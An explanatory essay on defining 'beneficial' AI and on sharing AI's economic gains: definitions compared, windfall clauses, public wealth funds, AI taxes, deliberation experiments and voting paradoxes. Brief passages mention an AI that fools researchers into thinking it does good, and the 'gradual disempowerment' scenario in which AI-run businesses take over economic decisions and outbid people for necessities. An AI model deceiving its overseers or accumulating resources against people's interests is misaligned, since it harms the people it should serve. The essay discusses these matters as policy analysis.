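Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, defines "beneficial" in *'Beneficial'* (2016) as a "speaker-dependent variable" that stands for whatever the speaker means by "really actually good". Someone without a worked-out theory of ethics can use it to mean whatever they ideally ought to want. The word is useful even before anyone agrees on what is good, because researchers need to distinguish an AI system that does good from one that has only fooled them into thinking it does. But the definition doesn't settle what is beneficial when an owner and a worker mean different things by "good".

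In 2004, Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition, his best-known proposal for filling in the placeholder. An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, then act on those wishes where they agree. The owner and the worker might want the same thing once they understood each other's lives, in which case their current disagreement would come from ignorance or bias.

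The extrapolated people might also still disagree. Yudkowsky anticipated this and suggested that the system should need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to stop them from doing something they would regret. This is a sensible precaution in case the system is wrong about what people want, but acting only on shared wishes favours whoever already has what they want. In the 100-person society, if the extrapolated owners would keep their gains and the extrapolated workers would share them out, the system would not intervene, and the owners would still have the money.

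Nobody knows how often people's extrapolated wishes would agree. The law students stayed biased about fairness even after listing the weaknesses in their own case, which is mildly discouraging. But Yudkowsky imagines a far more thorough change in people's thinking than that exercise, and no experiment has come close to producing one.

### What people are able to do

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, begin with the observation that about half of the frameworks for ethical AI don't mention producing benefits at all. Others count the money that developers earn from selling AI, which they can earn even if the product doesn't work. London and Heidari turn instead to capabilities, the idea from Sen and Nussbaum that what matters is what people are actually able to do and be. Their model describes one person at a time:

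1. List the resources the person can get, including money, information and any AI system they could buy.
2. Add the personal characteristics and social conditions that affect what the person can do with them. A library is little use to someone who can't read, or who lives in a village without a bus.
3. Work out every combination of activities and states that the person could achieve by using the resources in different ways. London and Heidari call these combinations functionings, and the whole set of them is the person's freedom.
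4. Keep only the combinations that meet a minimum standard for each basic capability, such as health, practical reason and control over one's surroundings. These make up the person's *real* freedom.
5. Compare the achievable combinations by the person's own considered goals.

The second and third steps amount to a formula:

functionings = *f*(resources; social conditions, characteristics)

The fourth step implies that no use of AI may leave a person who had some real freedom with none. This condition protects even people who never use the technology, such as a job applicant rejected by screening software she does not know exists. It is deliberately weak, allowing people to lose some options if they stay above every minimum and get something worthwhile in return. The fifth step adds protection because people are also entitled to pursue a reasonable life plan of their own. London and Heidari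 hold that AI confers meaningful benefit when it helps people advance such plans while respecting their basic rights.

The model rates each of a person's goals separately instead of combining them into one score. Suppose a support agent cares about her career and her family, and rates each out of ten. She can work long hours in a skilled job (8 for career, 3 for family), work part-time (5 and 6) or take a dull job nearby (4 and 5). She can rule out the dull job because part-time work is better on both counts, but neither of the other two is better than the other on both. If AI then eliminates the skilled job and makes an easier one possible (2 and 9), she loses one of her best options and gains another. Economists could combine her ratings into a single number and tell her whether she was better off overall, but London and Heidari think that such a number can misrepresent what she values.

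This answers much of Roff's objection, since a gain to owners can't justify pushing a worker below the minimum. But above the minimum, the steps describe what happens to each person and give no rule for weighing an owner's large gain against a worker's small loss. They also leave largely open whose interests to include, beyond giving priority to people whom society has served badly.

### A result for each group

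*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a way to measure something similar. It examines 28 cases in which organizations used AI in fields such as health care, education and software, and finds systems that did well on standard tests but poorly in use. A widely used hospital model, for instance, missed 67% of sepsis cases. Developers optimized another system for an insurer's costs instead of patients' needs, and it enrolled too few Black patients.

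They define an AI system's usefulness as a change in someone's ability to achieve a goal:

usefulness = capability after − capability before

Capability here is a list of measurements, such as the quality of someone's decisions and how much they remember later. Researchers would report these measurements separately for each kind of user, goal and setting, because an average can hide serious harm to one group.

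They also let the evaluator choose between two baselines. Suppose a programmer solves 50 of 100 test problems before she gets an AI assistant. A year later, she solves 80 with it and 45 without it. The assistant adds 35 problems to her current unaided score, but that score is five lower than it was a year earlier. A firm that wants more software this quarter would quote the gain of 35, and the programmer might care more about the loss of five if she were looking for another job.

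Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the method with an imaginary organization deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The seller advertises a score of 89% on a standard test and 32% faster work. Mondal and Bhardwaj would instead report separate results for senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the software. This is a large improvement on a single average, but someone still has to choose which groups to include. Their list omits graduates who would have joined as junior engineers if the firm had kept hiring, and the payroll data suggest that such people may be the first to lose out from AI.

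### The hundred people again

| Definition | Who counts | What to measure | Baseline | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles | As many people as possible; all of humanity | Prosperity and empowerment, with no set measure | None given | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI's charter | All of humanity | Benefit, harm and concentration of power, with no set measure | None given | OpenAI |
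| Anthropic's purpose and pillars | Humanity in the long term; everyone | Five aims, including growth and shared benefits | None given | Anthropic, with comments from its trust |
| Russell | Everyone whose preferences the machine serves | Satisfied preferences, added up | The machine's other options | The machine, from people's behaviour |
| O'Keefe | All whose lives can go well or badly | Well-being, with fairness as a further goal | None given | Democratic institutions where possible |
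| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Humanity | What people would agree in wanting if they knew more | What happens if the machine doesn't act | People's better-informed selves, as the machine predicts them |
| London and Heidari | Each person the AI affects | Basic capabilities and life plans | The person's options beforehand | Each person, above a common minimum |
| Mondal and Bhardwaj | Each group on the evaluator's list | Change in ability to reach a goal | Before AI, or without it now | Whoever chooses the list and the measures |

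Compared with life today, the AI outcome is beneficial by Russell's definition if people care only about their own incomes and the logarithmic measure is right. It is also beneficial by O'Keefe's main goal, though his concern for fairness counts against it. It benefits "humanity as a whole", the phrase in OpenAI's 2015 announcement, if that phrase refers to the total. But Russell's machine would also have the owners repay the workers if it could do so without shrinking the total, because the money does more good in the workers' hands.

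The outcome isn't beneficial if "all of humanity" means each person and we compare it with today. It also doesn't meet the Asilomar principles on sharing, or Anthropic's fifth pillar if that is about what people have left after their losses. Growth of 116% would satisfy the first half of Anthropic's fourth pillar. Whether the outcome would satisfy the second half, about everyone's chance of a good life, depends on what an income of 30 can buy.

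London and Heidari's condition depends on the same thing. Where clinics are free and rents are low, a worker earning 30 may still be above every minimum, but in an expensive city with private medicine, the same income could leave her without treatment. Even in the first case, the workers could reasonably complain, because they have lost options and received nothing in return. To apply Yudkowsky's proposal, we would have to know what the hundred people would want if they understood far more than they do.

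Mondal and Bhardwaj's method produces no verdict unless someone chooses weights for the groups. If it measured income, it would show +800 for each owner, +20 for each professional and −10 for each other worker, whereas an average would show +81.5 for everyone. AI companies could publish their claims about shared benefits in the same form, with the baseline date and a separate entry for people left worse off.

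## Can the losers be compensated or given a say?

A list of each group's gains and losses would show who needs help. A society could then pay the people who lose from AI or give them a say in decisions about it. In the 100-person society, covering the workers' losses would take about 6% of the winners' gains, and during 2026 companies and politicians proposed several ways to raise large sums from AI. Whether the payments would continue is less certain, because people whose work nobody needs have little bargaining power.

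### A promise made early

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits, and that they sign it before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of everything the world produces that year. The brackets work like those of an income tax:

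| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

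A company with only a small chance of such profits gives up little by signing, so the promise is easiest to make while nobody knows who will win. It also doesn't require a political majority, and the money can cross borders, which tax revenue rarely does. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and they worry that companies would find loopholes or break the promise.

Under the brackets, what a company owes depends on how much it earns, which may have little to do with how much other people lose. Suppose the 100-person society were the whole world and the owners' 10,000 were all profit. If one company earned it all, it would owe about 4,500, eight times what the workers lost. A hundred equal companies would owe only about 85 in total, although the workers would have lost just as much.

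OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and assigned everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it restructured and replaced the cap with ordinary shares, giving the nonprofit about a quarter of them. This may bring the nonprofit more money if OpenAI's profits are moderate, but it would bring far less if they are extreme, which is the case the cap was meant for.

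### A public share in AI companies

A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns for its citizens. Norway built one from oil revenue, and Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI proposed one for AI in a policy paper on 6 April 2026, which also called for faster safety-net programmes, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* gives the argument for such a fund, which is that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them.

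The proposals differ widely in size. Moon (2026), in Engadget, cites a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea of a 5% stake from each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50%. His bill, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on every AI company with yearly sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

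At the valuations of the time, the fund would hold about $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the senator's office. Paying out 5% each year would give everyone in America a little over $1,000. Someone who lost a $50,000 salary would get back about 2% of it, whereas Altman's 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund would have replaced about a quarter. If the fund held a 5% stake in the same companies, it would pay each person about $100 a year.

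The fund may not have the cash to pay even the $1,000. The bill would forbid it to sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms aren't profitable. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, but a company that is losing money would have to borrow or invest less to pay them.

Public ownership of AI companies has some unusual supporters. In June, President Trump said that AI companies might give "pieces" to the American public, which would become a partner in them. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making the companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. The bill proposing this was less than a month old at the time, so that support has not been tested by a campaign against it. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British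 member of Parliament Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns.

One objection is that a government that owns AI companies would be too powerful. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a merger of state and corporate power and could lead to social surveillance. Another objection is that the government would go easy on companies whose profits it shared. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Sanders hopes the fund would use its votes to stop companies from doing harm, but blocking a harmful project that is profitable would reduce the fund's dividends.

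Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the biggest public pension plans are likely to profit from the AI boom long before anyone sets up a wealth fund. These gains would require no new law and would help the teachers and officials who belong to those plans, but they would do much less for a graduate who can't get a first job.

### Taxes and cash

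A government can also tax AI's gains and spend the money. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He would use it if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Polcz and Bearer-Friend argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner of AI.

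According to *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence*, OpenAI's paper includes a levy on companies that cut costs substantially by replacing people with automated systems. Such a levy would discourage automation and raise money from the firms that automate most. But a new firm that uses software instead of employees from the start has replaced nobody, so it might pay nothing while driving an older, taxed competitor out of business. A tax on profits would apply to both firms in the same way.

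Taxes can discourage investment, but in a paper first circulated in 2017, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that under plausible conditions governments could compensate people who lose from AI with taxes that don't discourage useful activity. In the 100-person society, the owners could compensate the workers even through a much less efficient tax. If half of the money were lost to costs and reduced investment, the owners would give up 1,100 in total to get the workers their 550, and each owner would still have 890.

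The harder practical problem is deciding who has lost because of AI. Economists don't yet agree whether AI caused the fall in young people's jobs, so an official could hardly decide it for one applicant. Giving everyone the same amount avoids the question but costs more. Paying 10 to each of the hundred people would cost 1,000 instead of 550, because the professionals and owners would receive it too.

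Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, proposes tying government help to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer training grants, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance, with extra support for the worst-hit industries. If unemployment rose beyond anything seen before, Anthropic would consider basic income, wealth funds and other ways of sharing company stock, though it says it is less certain about the right answers there.

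In the 100-person society, this plan might never reach its second stage, because the workers could all keep their jobs but earn 30 instead of 40. Anthropic partly anticipates this and asks governments to also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income. It also pledged $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for fellowships. This is about a dollar per American, so it could help find out which kinds of compensation work but couldn't pay for any of them.

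*Democratising AI* (2023) lists two aims of sharing AI's profits: easing the burden of job losses and recognizing the human labour and creativity behind AI. Compensation for job losses would go to people who lost work, even if no AI system learned from their writing. Payment for contributions would also go to novelists and programmers who are doing well. Sanders uses the second argument when he says that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, but his fund would pay only Americans.

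### Would the payments last?

Today, employers need people's labour and governments need the taxes on it, so both have a reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. Workers can also demand more by threatening to strike, but if AI did most of the work, a strike would do employers and governments little harm.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence on human labour has helped keep economies and governments working in people's interests, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it. Votes and consumer choices also matter, but they are easier to exercise when people have money and when powerful organizations need them.

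In their milder scenario, compensation succeeds. People live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and use a growing share of resources, and markets respond less and less to what people want. In the harsher scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so even necessities become unaffordable in a very rich economy. A fixed cash payment would offer little protection against that.

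Taxing AI could even weaken citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in 2025 and called the danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects many oil states. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay responding to them, describes how oil revenue lets rulers ignore their citizens and stay in power, and how AI could do the same for whoever controls it.

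Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both had autocratic rulers who came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better than either country, and it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil.

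These cases suggest that people benefit from such wealth if they have power before it arrives. The cases are less reassuring about AI than about oil, because an autocrat with oil still needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

Alaska shows that a dividend can be cut even in a democracy. The state constitution protects the capital in its oil fund but not the yearly payment to residents. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed roughly half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Sanders's office cites Alaska as a precedent, and payments under his bill would also need approval each year, from Congress.

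### Does growth make generosity cheap?

Optimists reply that a much richer society could afford to help everyone. Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity", and the arithmetic supports him. If each owner's income doubled again to 2,000, repaying the workers would take less than 3% of it. Governments also look after people who don't work. Pensioners produce little taxable output, yet they receive some of the largest payments rich democracies make, and politicians rarely dare to cut them.

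Public social spending and foreign aid are two historical tests of whether people give more as they get richer. Within rich countries, public social spending rose from almost nothing in the early nineteenth century to about a fifth of national income today. The economic historian Peter Lindert attributes much of this rise to the spread of voting rights, alongside rising incomes and ageing populations. But recipients of foreign aid can't vote in the countries that pay for it. In 1970 the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. They have become much richer since, but as a group they have usually given about half of that share or less.

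Growth therefore seems to make generosity affordable without making it happen, and people who can vote do better than people who rely on goodwill. That favours the optimists as long as elections remain free and governments obey the results. The pessimists' forecast is also far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed many people, workers would keep some bargaining power.

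### Enough money, but not equal standing

Some philosophers think compensation can fail even when it arrives on time. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should care mainly about how people treat one another, not about making up for bad luck. She imagined a state that sends cheques to people with unmarketable talents, along with a letter explaining that nobody else values what they have to offer. The money might be generous, but the letter tells them they are inferior. A payment to people whom AI has made "surplus" could carry much the same message.

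Anderson's alternative, which philosophers call relational equality, is a society where everyone can take part as an equal and no one can exploit, humiliate or ignore others. Income matters here because very poor people can't take part. But the workers in the 100-person society could get their 40 back and still have no influence over the ten people who own almost everything.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives another reason for concern. Pettit says one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit later suggested testing for freedom by whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

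Suppose two workers each receive 10 a year. One gets it from an owner who chooses to be generous, and the other has a right to it that she can enforce in court. The first worker has to be careful what she says about the owner. On Pettit's view, this is a reason to prefer a guaranteed payment to charity. He has defended basic income partly on these grounds, since someone with a secure income can leave a boss who bullies her.

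The argument about standing doesn't always favour keeping jobs. In *Private Government* (2017), Anderson compared many American workplaces to dictatorships because employers control what people wear, when they may use the toilet and sometimes what they do at home. A closely monitored call-centre worker might gain independence by exchanging her job for a secure income. But she would be worse off if work had been her main source of respect and she found no other.

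Amodei agrees that money isn't enough. He writes that the need for meaning, purpose and agency is ultimately more important than the need for income, but that policy can't address it directly. Pettit and Anderson would dispute part of this, because laws affect agency by determining who may vote, who sits on a company's board and who can take an employer to court.

### Asking the public

Several experiments have tested whether AI can help large numbers of people take part in decisions. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and used it to train a model. The model showed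 less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and it performed about as well at language and mathematics.

The constitution didn't include the statements that participants disagreed on. These included the statements that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and that it should put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. Leaving them out is reasonable when the aim is a set of rules that most people accept, but an owner and a worker need a decision on questions like these.

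In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one it predicted would rank highest. The members criticized that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. However, participants only had to endorse a statement and didn't have to give anything up.

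In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that represent individual people. An agent interviews someone and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In each round, every agent sends one message, and then a separate AI system redrafts the policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for large groups of AI agents, with the agents representing invented people. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, and the invented people were readily satisfied with the wording.

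To create real conflict, the researchers switched to dividing a budget between four priorities. They measured an agent's influence by how close the group's budget came to what the person it represented had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

For example, if someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives 25 to each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

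In almost 6,000 such discussions, people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least. If better agents cost more, an owner could buy more influence than a worker could.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three ways of setting a budget. In one, participants joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent spoke for them, and in the third, they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. On these ratings, the agent closed a little over half of the gap between the single system and taking part in person. It closed 68%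 of the gap on a longer satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on a questionnaire about fairness.

These results are encouraging about how the process feels. They are weaker evidence on conflicts between owners and workers, because the other parties in the discussion were AI agents playing invented people, and there was no real money to divide. Some participants also felt that their agent gave in too easily, and one described it as "steamrolled". Of those asked, 80% were at least moderately worried that someone might manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

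### When every plan loses a vote

Voting doesn't remove the conflict either. Suppose office workers, manual workers and pensioners are equally numerous and have to divide an AI dividend of 90. There are three plans:

| | Office workers | Manual workers | Pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Plan C | 30 | 0 | 60 |

If each group votes for whichever plan pays it more, B beats A with the votes of manual workers and pensioners, C beats B with those of office workers and pensioners, and A beats C with those of office workers and manual workers. Each plan therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. For example, B wins if it faces the winner of a vote between A and C, while A wins if it faces the winner of a vote between B and C.

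In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape this kind of problem entirely. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
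- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting gives a consistent answer when people disagree only about how high a single tax should be and each prefers rates closer to their own favourite. Disputes over how to divide money are especially prone to cycles, because any plan can lose to another that takes money from one group and offers it to the rest. The 100-person society avoids cycles only because the 55 workers can win every vote, and they could use that power to take far more than they had lost.

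The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings, and so ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. A social welfare function that compares people's well-being can give a consistent ranking and meet suitable versions of the conditions, but somebody then has to decide how much a worker's loss counts against an owner's gain.

### Consultation without power

People can also take part in a discussion without affecting the decision. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public participation, ranked forms of participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and called it tokenism if officials did not have to act on what they heard.

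Most of what AI companies offer is consultation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company received more than 400 responses to its proposals before it closed the inbox. Anthropic says workers and unions know things about AI's effects on jobs that no dataset shows, and it plans to engage them directly. Both companies may learn a lot this way, but they can ignore what they hear. Since most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, an invitation to comment may not reassure them.

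German law gives workers votes by reserving half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees for their representatives, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Sanders's fund would go further by holding half of the voting shares. A seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that hurt the public, and Sanders says it could try to stop decisions that lead to widespread job losses. He told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was not enthusiastic about the idea and that the companies' chief executives didn't want the public to be able to refuse their projects.

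But the president would nominate the commission's members from a list Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. Workers would have a say only through their votes in national elections, in which AI is one issue among many. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizens' assemblies instead, whose members are chosen by lot. An assembly of a hundred people with the same proportions as the 100-person society would include 55 workers and only ten owners. But it would give workers power only if the government had to follow its decisions.

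### People outside the country

Nearly all of these plans cover people in only one country. OpenAI's fund would give a stake to every citizen, and Sanders's would pay everyone in America. Anthropic's framework is about the United States, though the company thinks its principles apply everywhere. A call centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American AI system would get nothing from any of these three plans, and she can't vote for the politicians who might change that.

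If the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes to distribute were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. That is negligible for an American who has lost a job, but it is two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day. A fund that wanted to do as much good as possible would therefore send most of its money abroad, and American voters might not support that for long.

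Giving foreigners a say is harder still. A natural principle is to give everyone affected by a decision a vote. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows who is affected until they know what the decision will be, and that the vote would have to include anyone who *might* be affected. For AI, that could be everyone. A narrower rule might give a voice to groups with an identifiable stake, such as data workers and the staff of foreign contractors.

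### A veto can harm people too

If consultation is too weak, the people who stand to lose could have a veto. Each worker in the 100-person society could then refuse the AI outcome until the owners offered at least 10. But a single worker could hold out for 1,000, since the society as a whole gains 8,150. With 55 workers bargaining like this, the society might never reach an agreement that would leave everyone better off.

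When AI helps to develop medical treatments, a delay also leads to deaths. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through American or European regulation, and he fears that AI will produce more candidates than regulators can handle. If a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, more than 800 people would die for each month of delay. Those people usually don't know that an earlier decision could have saved them, so they are less likely to organize than workers who have received a redundancy notice.

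In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways for the law to protect people. Under a property rule, nobody may take what belongs to you unless you agree to a price. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay what a court or another outside body decides it is worth. Workers protected by a property rule could stop AI from replacing them, while workers protected by a liability rule could only sue the AI's owners for failing to pay.

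A liability rule suits the workers' loss of 10 fairly well, because money can make up for most of it. The case for a veto is stronger where basic liberties are at stake, because a government that could monitor everyone and then pay them for the intrusion would still dominate them in Pettit's sense.

Limiting any veto to a particular use of AI would help. A union could delay the automation of a call centre without delaying a cancer trial, but a commission that stopped a company from training its next general-purpose model might delay both. Patients would have as good a claim as workers to a seat on a commission with that power.
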